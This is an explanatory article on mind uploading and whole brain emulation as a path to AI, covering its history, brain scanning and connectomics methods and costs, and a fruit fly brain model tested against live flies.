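# Mind uploading and partial human uploads as a route to AI

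## What mind uploading is and why it was proposed as a way to build AI

Mind uploading is the proposal to make a running computer copy of a particular person's mind from data about their brain. In the version that researchers discuss most, technicians would preserve the brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph the slices under microscopes and use the pictures to build a computer model of the brain. This method is called whole brain emulation. The model, or emulation, would reproduce the workings of the entire brain closely enough to behave as that brain would, including over long periods. An upload is an emulation of a particular person. Much of the technical discussion goes back to *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

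People have wanted uploads for reasons including surviving death and studying the brain. According to *Everything and More*, a philosophy paper on uploading's prospects, advocates have also presented it as the most promising route to human-level AI and to superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds in almost every field. They reason that brains already produce intelligence, so an accurate enough copy of a brain's parts should too, even if the engineers who made it don't understand how intelligence arises. Some researchers have since suggested that partial uploads might be useful sooner. These are models that capture only part of a person or brain: some regions, some timescales, or only outward behaviour.

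### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches (dendrites) that bring signals in, and one long fibre (the axon) that carries signals out. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage climbs past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels along the axon. One neuron's spikes all look much alike, so most of the information seems to lie in their timing and frequency.

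An axon usually meets another neuron at a tiny junction called a synapse. When a spike arrives, the synapse releases chemicals called neurotransmitters, which make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Some synapses have a large effect and others barely any. Their strengths change with experience, and new synapses form while old ones disappear. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity, and they are how a brain learns and remembers. A copy of a brain would therefore probably need to reproduce the strengths of the synapses, as well as the connections, to preserve the person.

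A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. The roundworm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system biologists have mapped in full, has 302 neurons. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by the physician Maximilian Schons, gives figures of about 140,000 neurons for a fruit fly's brain, about 70 million for a mouse's and about 86 billion for a human's. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a human brain has 100 trillion or more synapses.

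A connectome is still far from a working brain. In September 2026 Google and the HHMI Janelia research campus published a map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections. *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*, IlSoftware.it's trade-press report on the release, cautioned that such a map mainly records shape and connection, and leaves out many of the cells' electrical properties and the dynamics of their neurotransmitters.

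### Scan, interpret, run

The 2008 roadmap divides the work into three steps: scanning the brain, interpreting the scan as a model, and running the model.

To scan a brain, technicians would first fix it chemically to preserve its structure, then slice it and image the pieces. The thinnest axons can be 50 nanometres across or less, roughly a thousandth of the width of a hair. The experts whom Sandberg and Bostrom gathered in Oxford in May 2007 therefore settled on a resolution of about 5 nanometres within each slice and 50 nanometres from one slice to the next. No known method can achieve this resolution through an intact skull, and Sandberg and Bostrom were pessimistic in their roadmap about finding one, so the scan would destroy the original brain.

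Software then has to turn an enormous stack of pictures into a model. It lines up the slices, corrects distortions, fills in missing data, and traces each neuron from one slice to the next. It also finds the synapses and sorts the cells into types. The hardest step is estimating from the images the numbers that govern how each cell and synapse behaves. Programmers combine the resulting inventory of parts with mathematical models of neurons to get a simulation that a computer can run.

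Running the model means updating the state of every modelled neuron and synapse in small time steps, each according to its inputs. The model also needs a simulated or robotic body, and surroundings that supply sights, sounds and touch. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson expected that an upload cut off from the world would go mad or attempt suicide. But he thought even crude fingers and eyes or ears might be enough for one that wrote novels or did mathematics.

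Later researchers kept most of this scheme and added a stage before the scan. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) divided the work into recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and emulation with embodiment. They wanted recordings from the living brain because firing rates, timing and the strength of synapses cannot be determined from wiring alone. Some recordings help set these values, and others, held back from the fitting, can test the finished model. For a human upload, much of this evidence would have to come from the living person's brain before the scan destroyed it, in far more detail than any current instrument can record.

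### Emulating a games console and simulating the weather

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator for an old games console is a program that lets a modern computer play the console's games by tracking the contents of the console's memory and carrying out each instruction as the console's processor would have. The programmers don't need to know anything about any particular game. They can also ignore the exact voltages inside the chips, because small fluctuations do not change whether a stored bit is a 0 or a 1.

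A weather forecasting model is a simulation, meaning that it imitates some features of a system and may diverge from it. The model divides the air into boxes and calculates averages for each box. Swirls of air smaller than a box still affect the larger flow, so the model has to approximate their influence, and after a couple of weeks its forecast has diverged from the real weather. A simulation can still be extremely useful.

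Sandberg and Bostrom traced the difference to what physicists call scale separation. In a computer, electric currents and logical operations occur at such different scales that a model of the logic can leave out the currents. Turbulent fluids have no such gap, so a model that omits the small scale gets the large scale wrong. Whole brain emulation assumes that brains are like computers in this respect, with a level of detail somewhere between atoms and the whole organ below which nothing more matters to behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that showing no such level exists would prove whole brain emulation infeasible.

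Nobody knows how much detail a brain emulation needs. Brains tolerate a good deal of internal noise, which suggests that the finest details can be left out. But experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron, so small disturbances can grow. This is less of a problem than it seems, because any serious emulation would include every neuron anyway. It would be more worrying if a single molecule could have the same effect. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants expected the right level to be somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the concentrations of chemicals inside each cell. Two thought that emulators might have to model complexes of proteins, at least at first.

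The roadmap also defines the distinction mathematically. Suppose a system has state x(t), input I and output O(t) = g(x(t)), and its state changes according to x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A model with state X, update rule F and output rule G simulates the system if it gives nearly the same outputs when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model could therefore match every output without being an emulation, if it produced those outputs in a different way.

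Under a strict reading of this definition, brains can't be emulated, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation might then behave differently from the original, but only in ways the original could have behaved.

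### A person, a generic brain, a simulation and a brain-like AI

Popular accounts tend to conflate several projects, including emulating a particular person and emulating a generic human brain. An emulation of a particular person would produce activity more like that of the original brain than of any other, and it would keep most of that person's memories and skills. For animals, the roadmap's test is whether people familiar with the animal can recognise it from the emulation. An emulation of a generic human brain would have the full range of human behaviour and the human capacity to learn, but it would not reproduce any particular person. It would therefore be no use to someone who hopes to outlive their body, but it might be enough for an engineer who wants a machine that thinks, provided that someone was willing to raise it.

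A simulation of a brain can be very large without being either of these. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, but most of the rest of the model was educated guesswork. Schons explained in the Asimov Press essay that the researchers had extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, at a resolution a million times too coarse to show a cell, and had given each neuron a fifth to a tenth of the synapses that a real one has.

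A simulation can also imitate a person without modelling a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues imagined a language model, a program that learns to predict text, trained on somebody's diary. It might reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it. An emulation of that brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

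Other AI systems borrow ideas from brains without copying them. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom described one form, "neuromorphic AI", as combining elements from biology without full biological realism. Today's language models run on artificial neural networks, which owe their name and some of their early inspiration to neurons, but their designers do not try to match the wiring of any brain. Schons compared them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers. Even specialists use the terms inconsistently. Schons classed language models as brain simulations in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025) but denied that they are brain simulators in the Asimov Press essay. In both, he held that they do not reproduce the brain's internal workings.

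### Why copying looked easier than designing

Hanson made the clearest argument for copying a brain. Suppose that AI is one of the hardest design problems there is, and that computers become as powerful as a human brain before anyone knows how to program them to think. Suppose also that neuroscientists learn how the brain's small units, such as single cells or synapses, work: what states each unit can be in, and how its state changes when its neighbours signal to it. They might still have no idea how a hundred billion such units add up to a mind. But if they could also record the state and connections of every unit in one brain, they could build a copy in software, and it should respond to inputs much as the brain did.

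Hanson compared mind uploading to porting a program, which means moving it to a new kind of computer. A programmer can port a program without understanding what it does, as long as they understand the language it is written in. Designing AI from scratch is like rewriting the program with no access to the original.

Mind uploading was attractive in 1994, and still in 2008, because it made the open-ended problem of building AI look finite. Sandberg and Bostrom remarked that nobody working on AI had a clear measure of how far they were from success, whereas brain emulation seemed to have a well-defined goal that people might reach by extending existing technology. They acknowledged assuming that a computer can calculate whatever the brain does that affects behaviour, that there is a right level of detail for the emulation, that scientists can understand the brain's components at that level,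 and that a machine someone could actually build can run the result.

They did not claim that researchers could succeed without understanding the brain, either. Researchers need some theory of brain function to decide which data to collect and to tell whether a model is working. The central question is how much theory they need, and the estimate has risen with experience since 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues described inferring a neuron's function from its structure as an unsolved challenge, so researchers still lack knowledge of the "language" at the level of single neurons, where Hanson's argument needs it.

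### From *Mind Children* to *Superintelligence*

People imagined mind uploading before anyone proposed it as a way to build AI. Sandberg and Bostrom traced the idea to the physicist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brains piece by piece with artificial parts, and they credited Ralph Merkle with the first careful technical analysis, in 1989. The roboticist Hans Moravec popularized the idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*.

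Moravec's best-known scene, which he retold in *After Life* (1989), is an operation on a conscious patient. A robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain, writes a program that models that tissue, and compares the program's signals with the real ones until they agree. While the patient holds down a button, the program stands in for the tissue. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves down a layer. At the end the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the surgeon connects the program to a new body.

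Moravec proposed uploading as a way for people to keep up with intelligent machines, not as a way to build them. He expected such machines to come soonest from robotics, and in *Dualism Through Reductionism* he called uploading a solution to "the annoying certainty that we will be overtaken" by superintelligent machines. Hanson reversed the order in *If Uploads Come First*, arguing that if AI proved hard, uploads would themselves be the first human-level software. Most of the essay is about what an economy of copyable workers would look like.

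In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom set aside philosophy and social consequences. They wrote about microscopes, image processing and neuron models, and estimated the computing power required. They called the roadmap a first draft and stressed that much of it was speculative.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists emulation as one of several paths to an intellect greater than ours, along with machine-designed AI and the enhancement of human brains. Its definition of emulation, "scanning and closely modeling the computational structure of a biological brain", and the three technologies it lists as prerequisites (scanning, translation and simulation) fit the roadmap's scheme. In an article for The Conversation that year, Bostrom wrote that this path would need very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough".

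He was less optimistic about the order of events. He expected cruder methods to produce a distorted, somewhat human mind before anyone made a faithful copy, and he thought the research would probably lead to neuromorphic AI even earlier. He also considered this a bad route, because the builders of neuromorphic AI could succeed without fully understanding what they had made. Hanson, by contrast, saw building without understanding as the whole appeal of uploading.

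As of December 2026, nobody has uploaded any animal to the satisfaction of neuroscientists. The most publicised attempt is a model of a fruit fly's brain that the company Eon Systems ran in a simulated body in March. It walks and grooms but cannot form a memory, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), and researchers dispute whether it counts as an upload. AI built by machine learning is far ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that prediction markets and forecasts based on computing power now centre on the 2030s for AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, while Schons expects the first human brain emulation to take decades.

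## Scanning a brain: what is captured and at what cost

Biologists can already scan a whole brain finely enough to find its synapses if the brain is very small. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) puts the volume of a fruit fly's brain at 0.0175 cubic millimetres, a mouse's at about 500 and a human's at about 1.2 million. The mouse brain is nearly 29,000 times larger than the fly's, and the human brain is 2,400 times larger than the mouse's. The steps are much the same at every size, so most disagreement about scanning a human brain is about speed, money and errors. Researchers also disagree about whether the scans record everything a working copy would need.

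### Preserving the tissue

Brain tissue starts to break down soon after its blood supply stops, so technicians preserve an animal's brain at the moment of death. They pump chemicals through the blood vessels to lock the proteins in place, then remove the brain from the skull. For electron microscopy, they then soak it in osmium or another heavy metal, which collects in the cell membranes and makes the cells' outlines visible.

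These chemicals have to seep into the tissue, which is harder in thicker pieces. Collins and colleagues report that improved stains now penetrate a whole mouse brain consistently. Technicians would have to cut larger brains into blocks first. Zanichelli and colleagues say that slabs about a millimetre thick work routinely, but that cutting them smoothly gets harder as brains get bigger. A bad cut can't be redone, because there is only one copy of the brain.

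Preservation keeps the structure of the tissue but stops its activity, so the scan captures the brain at a single moment. The voltages across membranes and any spikes travelling along axons are lost. This may not matter much for long-term memory, if memories are stored in the synapses.

### Slicing and electron microscopy

An ordinary light microscope blurs together objects less than about 250 nanometres apart, a distance five times the width of the thinnest axons. Electron microscopes resolve far smaller details, but their beams can only pass through a very thin layer of tissue. Researchers get around this in two main ways. In one, a diamond knife cuts slices 30 to 40 nanometres thick, a moving tape collects them, and the microscope images them one by one. In the other, the microscope repeatedly images the surface of a block, with an ion beam shaving off a few nanometres between images.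 Shaving gives finer resolution in depth and avoids the risk of losing slices, but it is slower.

Slices can fold, warp, tear or go missing, and any lost tissue leaves a gap in every axon that ran through it. If the images are 20 nanometres apart, an axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 of them, and some human axons run from the top of the brain to the lower spinal cord.

The finished images show the shape of each cell and the position and size of its synapses, but very little chemistry. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, they don't show which neurotransmitter a neuron releases, which receptors sit on the other side of the synapse, how the cell's ion channels are distributed, or the marker proteins that distinguish cell types. Receptors and ion channels largely determine how strong a synapse is and how easily a neuron fires. Gap junctions, where two cells connect directly and pass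 electrical signals without a neurotransmitter, are also hard to identify in the images.

Software can recover some of this. FlyWire, a public map of a female fruit fly's brain, labels most neurons with a main neurotransmitter that an AI program inferred from the images alone. But the same neurotransmitter can excite one cell and inhibit another, depending on the receptor, so the label doesn't always reveal a neuron's effect on the cells it connects to.

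### Swelling the tissue instead

Expansion microscopy, which dates from 2015, enlarges tissue so that a light microscope can resolve finer detail. Technicians soak a piece of preserved brain in a gel that binds to its molecules, treat it with chemicals that loosen the proteins from one another, and add water. The gel swells evenly in all directions and carries the molecules with it. Repeating the process with a second gel swells the tissue further. A sixteenfold expansion widens a 50-nanometre axon to 800 nanometres, which a light microscope can easily resolve.

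Zanichelli and colleagues describe the most complete demonstration so far, a method called LICONN. It had a resolution of about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth in samples of mouse brain, and its developers traced neurons about as accurately as the best electron microscopy projects. Because the microscope uses light, they could also label particular proteins with fluorescent antibodies and image them in the same tissue. This let them tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones directly, and mark gap junctions between astrocytes, a type of supporting cell in the brain. Other groups have labelled about 20 proteins in one piece of tissue.

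Twenty proteins are a small share of those in a synapse, and each extra round of labelling adds imaging time. Anyone scanning a person would need to know beforehand which proteins matter. Size is another problem. Collins and colleagues point out that a human brain expanded 24-fold could be more than 3.5 metres long, so technicians would have to cut it up before or after swelling it. There is no established way to do either without losing tissue at the cuts. Swelling can also distort or damage the gel. A grant abstract listed by HigherGov, a database of US government funding, describes a project that aims to expand pieces larger than one cubic millimetre to LICONN's resolution, about ten times the state of the art.

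### Tracing and proofreading

The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, took 16 years and appeared in 1986. Jain (2024) recounts in *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* that researchers coloured in each cell by hand from one picture to the next. Gerry Rubin, a senior author of the male fly map, was a student in the laboratory at the time. He told International Business Times (*Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*) that the group bought a huge computer for the job and took about two years to realise it was nowhere near powerful enough.

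AI now does most of the tracing. Microscopes imaged the male fly's nervous system in separate blocks, and Google's team used a generative model to fill the narrow gaps between them with plausible tissue. This makes the cells easier to trace, but the added tissue was never observed. Programs called flood-filling networks then trace the cells. A network starts from a point inside a neuron and spreads outward, classifying each neighbouring voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) as inside or outside the cell, until it meets a membrane on every side.

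The software may still split one neuron into several fragments or merge two neurons into one. Even rare mistakes are serious, because a single wrong merge can attach a whole branch, with all its synapses, to the wrong cell. People therefore check the result on screen and correct it. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops mapping methods, estimated that this proofreading accounts for more than 95% of a project's total cost.

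The proofreading effort depends heavily on the animal. Proofreaders spent an estimated 44 person-years on the male fly, or roughly half an hour per neuron. For a fragment of human cortex, Zanichelli and colleagues report more than three and a half hours per neuron, and the original release included only 104 proofread cells out of about 16,000 neurons. At three and a half hours each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, a year's full-time work for 150 million people. Any plan to map a human brain therefore assumes that software will take over nearly all of the proofreading.

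### Flies and a fragment of human cortex

After the worm, progress was slow for a long time and then sped up. According to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, the first insect connectome, of a fly larva with about 3,000 neurons, came in 2023. The FlyWire consortium followed in October 2024 with the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, which has 139,255 proofread neurons and more than 50 million synapses. It was built from 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), and scientists and experienced proofreaders had been correcting the tracing since 2019.

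In June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a map of an adult fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. LIMES Institute's *The complete central nervous system connectome of the fruit fly* reports that the map contains around 40 million synaptic connections. Google and Janelia's map of a male fly followed in September, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. The preprint of that work, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), reports that the map covers 166,691 neurons and that seven electron microscopes ran for 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue in voxels 8 nanometres across.

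News reports give different counts of the male fly's connections. International Business Times gave more than 300 million, while UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, from one of the project's funders, gave 124 million. The larger number counts every connection that software found, and the smaller one counts only those with both ends on a neuron that someone had proofread. The preprint reports that software detected 312 million postsynaptic sites, the receiving ends of connections, and that 40.1% of the connections had both ends on proofread neurons. That gives about 125 million, the makers' usual figure.

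Even the best connectome leaves out most of the connections that its makers detected. The missing ones mostly end on tiny twigs that nobody has attached to a cell. Automatic detection also missed about one in five real synapses, and roughly one in five of those it marked is false. Neuroscientists can tolerate these gaps and errors because strong connections consist of many synapses, and the map captures enough of them to show which neurons work together. Berg and colleagues say their map is about as complete as earlier ones, or more so. An upload might have to meet a much higher standard, depending on how much of a person's memory lies in weak connections.

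The largest comparable human sample is a cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons removed from a patient with epilepsy. It is about the size of half a grain of rice and less than a millionth of a human brain. Jain reports that scanning it took more than 5,000 slices and 326 days of imaging on one machine, and produced 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) of data. The sample contains about 150 million synapses.

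### What a mouse would cost

The mouse is the next target, and as of December 2026 nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British medical charity Wellcome, recommended aiming for a complete map in 10 to 15 years. It warned that proofreading the map with the technology then available might take about 100,000 person-years. According to Schons's Asimov Press essay, the report estimated that imaging would cost 200 to 300 million dollars, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and that proofreading would cost another 7 to 21 billion dollars. E11 Bio's version of the estimate adds 400 million dollars a year for two years to align the images and trace the cells.

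In the same essay, Schons argued that a mouse connectome is now possible in about five years for 100 million dollars. He attributes this 70-fold to 200-fold drop in cost to three techniques. One of these, expansion microscopy, makes imaging cheaper. Collins and colleagues put suitable light microscopes at 100,000 to 300,000 dollars each, against about 4 million for a multi-beam electron microscope. But imaging was a small part of the old estimate, and even free microscopes would have left a cost of more than 7 billion dollars, so nearly all of the savings have to come from proofreading.

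PATHFINDER, an AI tool that Google Research released in 2025, is one of the techniques that should achieve this. Schons says it can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. A mouse brain has a volume of 500 billion cubic microns. If the rate is per hour of a proofreader's time with the tool, the whole brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or some 3,700 person-years. That is one twenty-seventh of Wellcome's figure, but at the same cost per person-year, the work would still cost between $260 million and $780 million.

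The remaining saving has to come from E11 Bio's protein barcodes. Researchers insert genes into the living brain so that each neuron makes its own random combination of harmless protein tags. After death, they stain the tags with antibodies and image them in expanded tissue. Twenty tags, each present or absent, allow more than a million combinations, so two fragments with the same barcode very probably belong to the same neuron. Software can then join them even if a slice between them is missing, and can keep fragments with different barcodes separate.

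E11 Bio expects its combination of barcodes, expansion and AI to make whole-brain connectomics at least 100 times cheaper. A hundredth of Wellcome's proofreading estimate is 70 to 210 million dollars, close to Schons's total, so his figure is plausible only if E11 Bio's forecast about its own method is roughly right. Zanichelli and colleagues, Schons among them, describe the method as unproven at scale. To be uploaded this way, a person would also need gene therapy throughout the brain while still alive, a drawback that doesn't arise with mice.

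Institutional support is also uncertain. Under *BRAIN CONNECTS*, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health, one team set out to image 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, a fiftieth of the whole, as a test. In 2025 several American teams mapping the mouse brain lost federal grants because of cuts to Harvard, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images for the female fly map, has turned to smaller projects for researchers who don't have microscopes like his, instead of attempting a larger brain.

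### From a mouse to a human

Zanichelli and colleagues consider an electron microscope that scans with 91 beams at once. It can reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but they expect it to average 100 to 200 million after allowing for downtime and sample changes. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres, divided into voxels 10 nanometres across, contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels. At 200 million voxels a second, one microscope would take about 80 years to scan it, and 20 microscopes would take about four. Nobody has carried out such a scan.

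A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so scanning it would take about 190,000 microscope-years (80 × 2,400). Finishing in ten years would take 19,000 microscopes. At 4 million dollars each, the price of an earlier 61-beam model, they would cost around 76 billion dollars before maintenance, staff, slicing or proofreading. At the lower speed of 100 million voxels a second, the number of microscopes and their total cost would double. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 electron microscopes for a ten-year scan, which is in the same range.

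Slicing would be slow but easier to speed up. Collins and colleagues calculate that 200 automatic slicing machines could cut a whole human brain in about 11 years. Storage is also a smaller obstacle than Google Research once suggested, when it estimated that a human connectome could require a zettabyte (a billion terabytes) and considered this beyond existing technology. Collins and colleagues get about a fifth of that by using coarser 18-nanometre voxels, and the hard disks to hold it would have cost 2.3 billion dollars at 2023 prices. One compression method has shrunk such images up to 128-fold with little harm to the tracing.

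The time expansion microscopy would take depends on which microscope images the swollen tissue. The LICONN team used an ordinary laboratory microscope and took six and a half hours to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that speed, a human brain would take about 890,000 microscope-years. Collins and colleagues calculated about 11,000 microscope-years for a fast light-sheet microscope, which illuminates a thin plane of tissue at a time and dissolves each layer of gel after imaging it. Nobody has yet used that microscope on tissue expanded enough to reconstruct all of the dendrites and synapses. Its developers expanded tissue only twofold, which was enough to reconstruct axons.

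| Method | Basis of the estimate | Mouse brain (microscope-years) | Human brain (microscope-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast transmission electron microscope (Collins and colleagues) | Projection from working machines | 140 | 330,000 |
| 91-beam electron microscope (Zanichelli and colleagues) | Calculation at 200 million voxels a second | 80 | 190,000 |
| Expansion with an ordinary microscope (LICONN) | Measured speed on a tiny sample | 370 | 890,000 |
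| Expansion with a light-sheet microscope (Collins and colleagues) | Hypothetical combination | 4.7 | 11,000 |

The estimates for electron microscopes are not strictly comparable, because the transmission microscope in the table records finer detail within each slice. ExA-SPIM, a widely publicised light-sheet microscope, can image 50 cubic centimetres of expanded tissue a day. Collins and colleagues excluded it despite its speed because even 24-fold expansion would leave voxels about 42 nanometres across and 104 nanometres deep, which is probably too coarse to trace every neuron.

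At the hypothetical light-sheet speed, 333 microscopes costing 100 million dollars in total would scan a human brain in 34 years, and ten times as many would take three and a half. This is the main reason to think that human scanning might one day be affordable. Collins and colleagues suggested that expansion microscopy might make a human connectome feasible in 25 to 50 years, with a great deal of uncertainty, and that electron microscopy was unlikely to do so for a very long time.

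They recommended exploring X-rays before anyone invests heavily in a human project. X-rays pass through tissue several millimetres thick, so the brain needs far less slicing. A collaboration called SYNAPSE, which coordinates about ten particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays, has reached one cubic millimetre a minute. One machine running non-stop at that speed would scan a human brain in a little over two years. But SYNAPSE's images have a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is enough to locate cells and follow the larger fibres between regions, and the project does not plan to resolve synapses. Going from 300 nanometres to 10 would multiply the number of voxels by 27,000.

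### Why not scan a living brain?

A scan that left the brain intact would avoid the argument about whether a person survives destructive scanning. But every method that can resolve a synapse would kill a living brain. Electron microscopy involves cutting the tissue into slices less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, or shaving away its surface with a beam. Expansion microscopy separates the tissue's proteins from one another in a swollen gel.

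Living tissue scatters light, so the best microscopes for living brains resolve single neurons only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres, while a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. Even near the surface, the wavelength of light limits ordinary microscopes to details of about 250 nanometres. X-rays reach much deeper and could in theory resolve 10 nanometres in frozen samples, but the dose needed rises steeply with finer detail and would be far more than a living body could survive.

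Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is harmless and can scan the whole brain. Its signal comes mostly from hydrogen nuclei in the tissue, and a cube 10 nanometres across contains a million billion times fewer of them than a cube one millimetre across. The signal from a cube that small would be too weak to distinguish from noise.

A living brain also moves. During open-skull surgery, heartbeat and breathing move it so much that researchers recording from single neurons have to correct for the motion in software. Some synapses change within minutes, so a slow scan would combine parts of the brain as they were at different times. Zanichelli and colleagues mention two ideas for looking deeper into living brains: chemicals that make tissue transparent, and tiny implanted sensors called neural dust, which they regard as speculative. Both are ways of recording neural activity, and neither would make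 synapses visible throughout a human brain.

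## Turning a wiring diagram into a working model

Even a perfect scan would give modellers only a static map. To simulate how signals move through it, they need to know how strongly each synapse acts, how much input makes each neuron fire, and how both change as an animal learns. They also have to account for chemicals that drift between cells without crossing a synapse. The images show little of this, so modellers have to measure it separately, infer it or guess.

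### A neuron in two equations

One of the simplest models that still produces spikes is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It treats the whole cell as a single point, with one voltage and no dendrites or individual ion channels. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used it to turn 127,400 proofread neurons from FlyWire into a working model of a fruit fly's brain. Each neuron obeys two equations:

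dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, V₀ is its value at rest, and g is the input the neuron is receiving from its synapses, also in millivolts. dv/dt and dg/dt are the rates at which v and g change. T, the membrane time constant, sets how quickly the voltage responds, and τ sets how quickly an input fades. In the first equation, v returns to V₀ when there is no input, which is the leak. With an input, v moves towards V₀ + g instead.

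When a neuron fires, g in each neuron it connects to jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by 0.275 millivolts times the number of synapses between the two cells. The jump is positive if the sender excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. A neuron whose voltage passes the threshold fires, returns to rest, and does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds.

More detailed models include Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which track the opening and closing of ion channels, and multicompartment models, which divide a neuron's branches into pieces with separate voltages. These models take more computing power and need many more parameters for each cell, which a connectome doesn't supply.

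### Measured, predicted and assumed

Only some of what goes into the fly model differs from one neuron to the next.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Connections, and synapses in each | Different for each pair of neurons | Mapped from images |
| Excitatory or inhibitory | One sign per neuron | Software's prediction from images |
| Resting and reset voltage | −52 mV for all | Earlier fly research |
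| Firing threshold | −45 mV for all | Earlier fly research |
| Membrane time constant, T | 20 ms for all | Earlier fly research |
| Decay of an input, τ | 5 ms for all | Earlier fly research |
| Strength of one synapse | 0.275 mV for all | Adjusted to fit one behaviour |
| Firing without any input | Zero for all | Assumption |

Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one parameter, the strength per synapse. They chose a value at which sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second drove MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis (feeding tube), to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

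Whether each connection excites or inhibits is set by the neurotransmitters that software inferred from the images. Shiu and colleagues classed a whole neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its output sites seemed to release GABA or glutamate. Glutamate can have either effect in flies, and when the team treated it as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

The published values determine how much input a neuron needs in order to fire. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest and each synapse contributes 0.275, so 26 simultaneous inputs might seem to be enough. But each input adds 0.275 millivolts to g, not to v, and g fades four times faster than v responds. For a neuron at rest that receives a total jump of G at time zero, the equations give

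v(t) − V₀ = (G/3) × (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5)),

with t in milliseconds. The voltage peaks after about 9 milliseconds, at only 0.157 of G. G therefore has to be about 44.4 millivolts, which takes 162 synapses acting at once. If each sender made five synapses, 33 of them would have to fire together. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, who reused these values, also put the figure at roughly 160. Inputs that keep arriving can build up as well. About 5,100 a second, or 100 synapses each carrying 51 spikes a second, would hold g at an average of 7 millivolts.

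### Testing the fly model on live flies

When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired, as it does in a fly that tastes sugar. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the response depends on the measured wiring. But they had tuned the model on this response, so its predictions about other neurons are better evidence that the model works.

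They checked many of these predictions with optogenetics, a technique that genetically alters chosen neurons so that light switches them on or off. In the largest test, they activated 106 types of neuron one at a time and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was right about 95% of the types, but predicting no response every time would have been right about 87%, because only 14 types made the fly extend its proboscis.

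Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with the experiments. Without the large screen, 84% did, which is the fairer measure and still impressive for a model with one adjustable number. Some correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not when the fly tasted strong sugar, and live flies did both.

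Some of the model's errors have a clear cause. Activating a neuron type called Phantom makes a live fly extend its proboscis but has no effect on MN9 in the model. Phantom seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which releases the cells downstream from inhibition. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom has nothing to inhibit. The model also failed on Usnea, a type that probably depends on neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model leaves out.

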